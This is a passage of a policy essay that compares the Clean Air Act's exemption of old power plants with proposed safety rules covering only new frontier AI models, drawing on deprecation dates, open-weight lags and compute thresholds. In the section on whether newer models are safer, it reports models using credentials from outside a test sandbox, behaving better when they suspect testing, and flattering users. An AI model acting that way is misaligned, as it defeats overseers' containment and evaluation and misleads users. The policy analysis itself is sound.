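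The 2003 rule treated like-for-like replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the value of the unit they were part of. A court struck it down in 2006. The rule could have exempted a lot of work, since even the Port Washington renovation cost less than 20% as much as a new plant.

EPA also proposed replacing the annual emissions test with an hourly one, first under Bush and again in Trump's first term. Legal Planet's *EPA’s Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency’s Duty* (2019) calls the second proposal "legally indefensible" and says the Bush administration apparently got the idea from the industry. The article also reproduces an EPA chart in which 35% of coal plants lack nitrogen oxide controls. EPA never finalized the second proposal. Since 2017, House Republicans have introduced bills that would write an hourly test into the Act.

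An hourly test would give owners a much clearer rule, and they would probably invest more, since enforcement of the annual test reduced investment at plants without scrubbers. But it would also reduce the legal risk of extending an old plant's life. In the earlier example, an overhaul that saves $5 per MWh keeps the exempt plant open until year 45. Total emissions then rise from 840 pounds to 930, close to the 960 pounds expected with no rule.

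Efficiency gains are unlikely to make up for the extra years of operation, since Bushnell and Wolfram found no sign that enforcement had made plants less efficient. A looser test makes more sense if a tight cap already covers every plant, or if the exemption ends soon. Otherwise it widens the gap between old plants and new ones.

### Faster approval for new plants

Owners may also replace old plants sooner if new ones are quicker to build. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a rule proposed in May, would let builders start on the non-emitting parts of a project before they have a permit. They could put up some buildings, pour concrete pads and connect utilities. Current rules forbid laying foundations or underground pipes for an emitting unit without a permit. EPA (2026) said the change would help power plants, factories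 and data centers.

Eleven groups objected in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), arguing that the Act requires a permit before anyone builds an emitting facility, and that "facility" means the whole plant. In nonattainment areas, the permitting agency must consider other sites and decide whether the project's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs. The groups say this review would mean little if the owner had already started major construction on its preferred site.

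The objection about sites is strong, because an agency would find it hard to reject a site where a company had already spent millions. The proposal would have a smaller direct effect on pollution, since the owner would still need a permit and the same controls before running the plant. For the same reason, it would do little to reduce new source bias. If six months of site work overlapped with the wait for a permit, a new plant might open six months earlier, but its scrubber would cost as much as before.

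On 1 December 2026, Congress sent the president a broader permitting bill, meant to speed up construction of both clean energy and fossil fuel projects. The bill weakens several environmental and historic preservation laws (Treisman 2026, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*). Clean energy and fossil fuel advocates both supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster (Gearino and Lavelle 2026, *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*). Faster approval for a wind farm or gas plant could shorten a coal plant's life even if the rules for the coal plant stayed the same.

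### Coal plants since 2025

In 2024 EPA adopted carbon dioxide standards that came close to giving old coal plants an end date. The requirements depended on how long the owner planned to run the plant. A plant that would close before 2032 faced no new limit. One that would close before 2039 had to get 40% of its heat from gas by 2030, and one that would run longer had to capture 90% of its carbon dioxide by 2032. This dealt with the main problem of retrofits, which is that an owner may have to buy expensive equipment for a plant about to close.

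On 14 September 2026, before any of those deadlines arrived, EPA (2026) repealed most of the 2024 standards, including all the requirements for existing coal plants. The agency called the costs unreasonable and said carbon capture was not available at the scale and pace required. It estimated savings of up to $310 billion. It also expects coal production for power plants to rise more than tenfold, which is plausible only relative to a forecast in which the rules had closed most of the plants.

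For now, the repeal leaves carbon dioxide rules much like the sulfur dioxide rules of the 1970s. New coal plants must capture part of their carbon dioxide, and existing ones face no national limit. EPA has proposed repealing the standards for new plants as well. That would close the gap by leaving no rule for any plant, which produced the most pollution in the sulfur dioxide example.

The federal government has helped coal plants in other ways. In April 2025 President Trump gave dozens of them a two-year exemption from tighter mercury limits that EPA had adopted the year before. In May the Energy Department used emergency powers to order the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open, days before its owner planned to close it, and later renewed the order.

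Many of the plants that stay open because of these measures will be old and exempt from New Source Review, but their survival isn't evidence about grandfathering. The boiler study is about the choices owners make when old and new plants face different costs, and an owner under a federal order to keep running has no such choice. Mercury limits and the 2024 carbon standards applied to existing plants with and without scrubbers, so relaxing them can help both groups.

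These measures could badly distort the results of a future study. Suppose owners planned to close four of every 100 exempt boilers in a given year and one of every 100 regulated ones, only because the exempt boilers were older. If the government ordered all of them to stay open, both groups would have a retirement rate of zero. After adjusting for age, a researcher might conclude that the exemption had kept the older boilers open, when the orders had done so. The published boiler study doesn't have this problem because its data end years before 2025.

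### Temporary turbines at an AI data center

Even an exemption with an end date can let a large power source avoid the permit a power plant would need, as in Southaven, Mississippi. Mobile gas turbines there power Colossus 2, a data center run by the AI company SpaceXAI, and had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. Mississippi treats them as mobile equipment that will stay less than a year, so they don't need the permit. A permanent plant under construction at the same site does need one.

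The main pollutants are nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by mixing ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. The permanent plant must have SCR, but most of the temporary turbines don't have it.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. It then compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines had risen by about half, the most unusual increase among the 656 urban locations examined. The increase extended downwind and grew as turbines arrived, and the two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

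About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The researchers estimate that the turbine fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. The satellite evidence that the turbines polluted the air is strong, but the death estimate is less certain because it depends on estimated emissions and simplified models of how the pollution spreads. Using a more recent estimate of how deadly fine particles are would nearly double the number of deaths.

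Turbines without SCR produced 78% of the fleet's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Adding SCR to all of them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Whether that looks worthwhile depends on how many years and which people the regulator counts. For a new turbine, Qiang and colleagues estimate these health benefits for each dollar spent on SCR:

| Years counted | Where the benefits occur | Benefit per dollar |
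| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All states | $0.18 |
| 2 | All states | $0.33–0.34 |
| 30 | All states | $1.49–1.62 |
| 30 | Mississippi only | $0.27–0.29 |

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) takes nine or ten years to pay for itself, so it fails a cost test that assumes a turbine will stay at a site for only one year. But the company that leases out the turbines depreciates them over 25 years and can move them to another customer. In South Australia, nine turbines installed as an emergency power plant in 2017 later moved to two other power stations under 25-year leases. If each new site counts as another short stay, a turbine could run for decades without SCR ever passing the test.

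These turbines are exempt because they are temporary rather than old, so they aren't grandfathered. But regulators are assuming, much as Congress did in 1977, that the equipment will soon be gone. In Southaven, permission for the turbines with SCR ends in December 2026, while most of the others, which are dirtier, can stay until dates between March and July 2027. The average emission rate of the turbines allowed to run will therefore rise by about 16% in January 2027.

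The turbines are partly defensible because connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, and electricity from the regional grid also pollutes. Once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the fleet does about as much harm per MWh as grid power, mostly because some grid power comes from coal. With SCR, the fleet would do less harm than the grid. The case for stricter rules is therefore that SCR, a proven technology that 14 units in the same fleet already use, would make the other turbines much cleaner.

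Qiang and colleagues recommend standards that follow a turbine from site to site, so that its owner would have to count the benefits of SCR over the turbine's whole working life. Federal standards adopted in January 2026 instead let eligible temporary turbines emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million for up to two years, compared with 2 parts per million for the permanent plant at Southaven. But the standards also allow for separate rules for portable turbines, and a proposal for those went to the White House for review in October.

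## Whether the lesson holds for AI rules that cover only new frontier models

A law that put strict safety duties on new AI models and none on existing ones would have the same structure as the 1977 amendments, and it could backfire in the same way. Testing a new model and building safeguards for it takes money and time, and the safeguards can make the model less useful by blocking some of what users want. Developers might then keep selling their older models for longer, and some customers who would have upgraded might not. If the older models are less safe, total risk could be higher than it would have been without the law.

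Open-weight models make the argument stronger. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. Unlike an exempt boiler, the parameters don't wear out, and people can go on copying them long after every new model has better safeguards.

Coal power was prone to this kind of failure because plants could last for decades, a scrubber made up a tenth to a fifth of the cost of a new plant, and a megawatt-hour from an old boiler was as good as one from a new boiler. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, differ on all three points, though not all of the differences are reassuring.

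### How long an old model stays in use

Most companies use a frontier model through its developer's API, a service that lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can switch the model off, and requests to it then fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates for its Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a similar list. Counting from the date in each model's name, some recent lifetimes are:

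| Model | Dated | Leaves the API | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
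| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

AI models have short service lives mainly because old and new ones need the same hardware. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old ones available. The owner of an old boiler has already paid for it and can't use it for anything else, whereas a developer that retires a model can run its successor on the same chips. Keeping the old model therefore becomes more expensive each time new ones improve.

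In the earlier retirement formula, a rule that costs *a* delays replacement by *a/g*, where *g* is how fast the profit given up by keeping the old unit grows. For AI models, *g* is large. Suppose that for each month a developer keeps an old model on its chips, the profit it gives up grows by 5% of that model's revenue. A rule that cost 10% of that revenue would then delay replacement by two months, whereas the scrubber in the power plant example delayed it by ten years.

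Customer demand can also keep an old model in service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after, according to OpenAI (2026), some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A critic quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* considered GPT-4o fundamentally unsafe because it was prone to flatter users and reinforce their delusions.

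This resembles what the objection predicts, since a model with a known safety problem stayed in use because people liked it better than its replacement. But no law had made GPT-5 more expensive, and the reprieve lasted about six months. A law that made new models noticeably less agreeable could keep more old models with known safety problems in use.

A model's retirement isn't always final, either. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again someday. An owner who scraps an exempt boiler loses the exemption for good, but a developer could bring back an exempt model years later unless the law treated its return as a new release.

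Open-weight models have no retirement date, and the best ones are not far behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had private models that good for longer, so the true lag could be greater.

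If a law exempted every model released before that day, the exempt models would include a downloadable one about as good as the best commercial model of three months earlier. Exempt models could also improve without retraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many models do better on the same task when given more computing power and time, much as an exempt boiler could produce more by running for longer.

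Still, people would keep these copies whether or not the law put duties on new models. Their long life makes the rule backfire only if the rule leads people to use them more.

### What the duties cost compared with a new model's revenue

Pollution control made up roughly a quarter of a regulated boiler's generating costs. Safety duties would have to be extremely expensive to make up as large a share of the leading AI developers' costs.

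SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Anthropic's retirement list implies that it released at least 12 models that year, counting releases that share an underlying model as one. If a law cost Anthropic $100 million per model, about Revesz's figure for scrubbers at a new power plant, the total for 12 models would be $1.2 billion, less than 2% of that revenue.

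Delay would cost much more than testing. If a new model raised that revenue by 10%, each month of waiting would cost about $540 million, so six days would cost more than the $100 million of testing. A developer in this position has little reason to keep its old model and a strong reason to finish the tests quickly, which could make the tests less careful.

The duties would burden a smaller company more. If they cost $100 million for a single model, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on them, close to the percentage a scrubber added to the cost of a plant. A law with high fixed costs could therefore lead small developers to keep selling their old models even if it barely affected the largest developers.

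New models can also be cheaper to use than the ones they replace. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). These prices are lower than those of the previous versions, and the new models produce text up to 30% faster. A new coal plant with a scrubber had no comparable advantage to offset its construction cost.

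The bigger difference from coal plants is that a developer can often add new safeguards to an old AI model without rebuilding it, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. The same model can run with different safeguards, as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. Fable has classifiers, programs that check for dangerous requests, and blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as writing code to exploit software flaws. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to approved organizations.

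The high cost of retrofits, a main reason for exempting old power plants, is therefore a weak reason for exempting old models that companies still host. A developer that has already built a classifier for its latest model should be able to add it to older models for much less than it cost to build, although the classifier may need adjusting and will use some computing power. However, nobody can force a retrofit on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because they can run the model without the classifier.

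### Whether a newer model is a safer one

The backfire argument holds only if new models would be safer than old ones even without the rule. The behavior of Claude models provides some support for this. Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which was released five months earlier (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

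Mythos 5 is still on offer, and Anthropic says it will not retire it before 9 June 2027. A rule that covered only models released from November 2026 would leave Mythos 5, the model with the much worse result, available but exempt for at least seven months. This is a drawback of exempting old models, although Anthropic could replace Mythos 5 sooner if a law made it expensive to keep.

The improvement may also be smaller in practice than in the tests, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

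Newer models can also do more damage. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while the slightly older Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, rediscovered 81.3%. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities there. This skill helps defenders, but it would also help attackers.

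Newer models' better behaviour therefore reduces risk, while their greater capability increases it. Mythos 5.2 violated its sandbox at about a thirteenth of the rate of Mythos 5, so its average violation would have to do almost 13 times as much harm to cancel the improvement. When people deliberately misuse a model, no such improvement in its own conduct offsets its greater skill. The difference in risk between old and new models then depends mostly on safeguards, which a law on new models would require.

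The earlier inequality for power plants shows what this means for the total. Suppose a new model would serve for 14 months, and a rule delays its release by two months, during which people use the old one. Risk is in invented units per month:

| Case | Old model | New model, no duties | New model, with duties | Total with no rule | Total with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models are safer, and the duties work | 10 | 6 | 3 | 84 | 56 |
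| New models are riskier, and the duties work | 10 | 15 | 8 | 210 | 116 |
| New models are safer, and the duties do little | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 84 | 86 |

When new models are safer and the duties work, the rule fails only if it delays release by more than six months. When new models are riskier, delay itself lowers total harm, so this part of the objection supports the rule. The rule backfires in the last case because two more months of the old model add more harm than a year of slightly safer new models prevents. The objection therefore applies most to duties that mainly produce delay and paperwork.

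The table adds up risk month by month, as if it were sulfur dioxide emissions. This is reasonable for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud or bad advice, but less so for a catastrophe that could happen only once. There, a brief period with a very dangerous model could matter more than years with a mildly dangerous one.

### When an old model can do the same work

An old model can replace a new one for some tasks but not others, so a rule on new models would affect users very unevenly.

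A model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for much ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues judged that Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. They contrast this with early 2025, when the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 attracted a lot of attention but, in their view, was not put to economically valuable use.

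Price already encourages this kind of switching. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points and Opus 58. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Kimi, so if safety duties raised Fable's price by 5%, a million output tokens would cost $42 instead of $40, compared with $10 for Kimi. Few customers who had stayed with Fable at $40 would leave because of the extra $2.

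Blocking users' requests could move more of them to older models than a price rise would. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8, and it uses Opus 5 for blocked biology requests. Safeguards on a new model therefore do send some work to older ones, but Anthropic does this on purpose because the older models are less capable and so less dangerous for those requests. Moving a dangerous request to an older model may make misuse less likely, unlike running an old boiler in place of one with a scrubber, which made the air dirtier.

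Users whose requests a hosted model refuses can also turn to an open-weight one. The number who do so probably depends on how many harmless requests the safeguards block by mistake. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked less than half as many requests as its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as strong. If that holds up, better safeguards can protect the public while giving legitimate users less reason to switch.

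Pollution from an exempt boiler depended on how many hours it ran, but someone planning a serious attack needs only one copy of a good enough model, old or new. If a downloadable model is already good enough, rules for new models don't take that capability away, however strict or weak they are.

A rule on new models could then do harm by slowing defenders. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox, and its engineer said each round left fewer and subtler bugs. If attackers already have an adequate old model, holding back the next one leaves some of those flaws unfixed for longer. This version of the objection is better than the one about customers who refuse to upgrade. It supports giving defenders early access under supervision, as Anthropic does with Mythos, more than it supports releasing every new model without safeguards.

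### When further training makes an old model new

Owners of exempt boilers could rebuild them part by part, and developers can do something similar with an existing model. Most models are first pretrained, which means they learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. They can continue this for months without repeating the pretraining.

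Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of where a law would draw the line between old and new models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. If a law exempted every model released before 1 August 2026 and let new versions inherit the exemption of their base, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be exempt, even though it was the best open-weight model in the world in December 2026.

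Anthropic's data also show how much more capable a model can become without new pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A test based on pretraining would treat these three quite different models as nearly the same. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, although its pretraining result was worse than that of GPT-4.5, which scored 137.

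A rule that treated a model as new after any change to its parameters would also cause problems. A shop that slightly adjusted an old model for its customer service would have to meet duties written for a frontier developer, so it might not make the change even if it would have made the model safer. EPA had the same problem with power plants, because its test could require a permit for turbine blade work that saved fuel.

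The European Union's AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Later models must comply from the start. In July 2025, before the European Commission had issued its guidelines, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that it was unclear how this applied to a new version of an old model. The firm wanted every modified version of an exempt model to be exempt too, because it thought any line between minor and substantial changes would be arbitrary and hard for downstream users to apply.

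The firm's concern was reasonable for small companies that make minor changes and have no documentation for the original model. But exempting all modifications would let a developer retrain an old base model as much as it liked during those two years. Ball's draft statute would instead make anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies an existing model the developer of the result. That would close the gap but leave open what "substantially" means, much as EPA and the utilities fought for decades over what "routine" meant.

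A numerical threshold would be clearer, but developers could split work to stay under it. If a model counted as new once further training used a quarter of the original computing power, a developer could run three rounds of 20% each and remain exempt. Adding up all the rounds since the original release would prevent this. But a threshold based on computing power could still miss an efficient method that greatly improved the model, so the rule would also need a test of what the modified model can do.

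### Dates, computing power and company size

Laws on frontier models don't have to depend on release dates. Many use the amount of computing power that went into training, and some add the size of the company. Each choice leaves out a different group:

| What brings a model under the law | What stays outside | How developers could avoid the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release after a certain date | Old models | Keep or retrain an old model |
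| Training above a certain amount of computing power | Models that need less | Train more efficiently, or use methods that don't count |
| A developer above a certain size | Models from smaller companies | Split the company or stay small |

A rule creates new source bias in the strict sense only if it exempts things by date, because an owner can then benefit from the exemption just by keeping something old. A computing power threshold exempts small models whether they are new or old.

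California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The definition doesn't depend on release date, so it covers old models above the threshold as well as new ones.

Developers can now build leading models without crossing that threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more. A threshold at 10^26 therefore might cover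 the most capable models but miss many that are nearly as capable.

This creates a different bias from the Clean Air Act's. A developer gains by making a model with less computing power, which it would want to do anyway to save money. The models exempted for using less computing power therefore keep getting more capable, unlike exempt old models, which fall further behind. Over a few years, exempting them could leave a more serious gap than exempting old models.

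Other measures have the same weakness if they cover only one stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but warns that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If the limits covered only pretraining, developers could do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could bring its own safety risks. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next model.

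The European exemption is closer to the one for old power plants, except that it has an end date. For models that developers host themselves, that date will probably come too late to matter much. Every pre-August 2025 model in the earlier table will have left its developer's API by January 2027, more than six months before the exemption ends. The exemption therefore gives developers no reason to keep old models longer, but the law will never apply to most of the models it exempted.

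The dates also suggest that developers did not value the exemption highly. Claude Opus 4.1 is dated 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 7 August, days after the cutoff. If the companies had badly wanted the two years of relief, they could have hurried to release the models in July. But they may have thought the duties light, and enforcement couldn't start until August 2026, so the timing is weak evidence of how they would respond to a much stricter law.

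### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of individual models, which would avoid most of these problems. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what such a developer should have to do, from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

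Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 (*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, 2026), the same month OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

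Training compute is also hard to measure. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed training run, or try a method that turns out not to help. The law would have to specify which of these count, and states could decide differently. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the most powerful models would probably outgrow whatever threshold legislators chose, but by Kaplan's figures, many leading models were below it a year later.

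A rule for models also misses dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. A rule for developers could cover these cases, including work inside a company that sells nothing. Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans no product until it reaches superintelligence.

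The approach also removes the need to define a new model. A developer could report every few months on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it trains, stores or offers, whatever their age. It would also report big decisions between those dates, without first settling whether it was releasing a new model or changing an old one.

This would remove the advantage older models have within each company, as long as the duties covered old and new models alike. Anthropic would have to deal with Mythos 5's sandbox violations whether or not it released a successor. If the law applied to large developers but required action only when they released a new model, older models would regain that advantage.

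A company could still evade a threshold for developers by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law already has ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among the handful of firms at the frontier. This is fairly convincing for a single corporate group, but less so for independent companies that share research or build on each other's models.

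They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend too little to be covered. They admit they don't have a very good answer. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence. They also warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

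The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi, is already only about three months behind the frontier, so foreign open-weight models could soon become a problem for American rules. Whether or not Moonshot spends $1 billion a year, an American regulator would have little power over a developer in China that simply published its weights. Regulating every old American model would not close this gap in enforcement, because it has nothing to do with a model's age.

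Legislators will probably need to change whichever trigger they choose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that recent changes in American administrative law make it harder for agencies to update such definitions quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That seems right, though falling training costs could eventually bring frontier work below $1 billion a year.

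### What to take from the power plant rules

The most useful lesson is to cover old models that are still in service. Congress had a reasonable excuse for exempting boilers that would have been very expensive to retrofit. A developer that hosts an old model has a much weaker excuse, because it can monitor the model, add classifiers or withdraw it. The law could let the developer choose among these options, so that it would not have to do expensive work on a model with few users and a month left in service.

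Any exemption should still have an end date, but it should be based on the lifespans of models, not power plants. Most of the models in the table lasted less than two years. If legislators want to reduce risk from existing models as well as avoid rewarding developers for keeping them, a six-month exemption would do more than a two-year one. They should also decide in advance how much further training ends an exemption, counting all of it toward one total.

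Cap-and-trade would work poorly for AI models. It suits sulfur dioxide because emissions are easy to measure and a cut at one plant can offset an increase at another. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk in units that companies could trade, and one developer's caution would not make up for a catastrophe caused by another. Limits on capability, such as those Pachocki proposed, may be useful, but they restrict what each developer builds and do not cap a total across developers.

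The assumption that replacing old with new is better doesn't carry over to AI either. Retiring an old boiler early almost never made the air worse if the new one had a scrubber, but moving everyone to a newer AI model can increase the danger if its abilities have improved faster than its safeguards. A rule that slows the move to newer models is therefore not automatically a failure.

Open-weight models need almost the opposite of what critics of the 1977 rules recommend. After Congress decided it had been too lenient on old boilers, it could make their owners pay for emissions in 1990 because the boilers were still there and the owners were known. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later law can reliably add a safeguard to every copy. Any check therefore has to come before release, even though that makes the rules stricter for new models than for old ones. Maier describes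 how Moonshot voluntarily did such a check on K3.1 Pro, measuring how well it could write working exploits and deliberately reducing that ability before publishing the weights.
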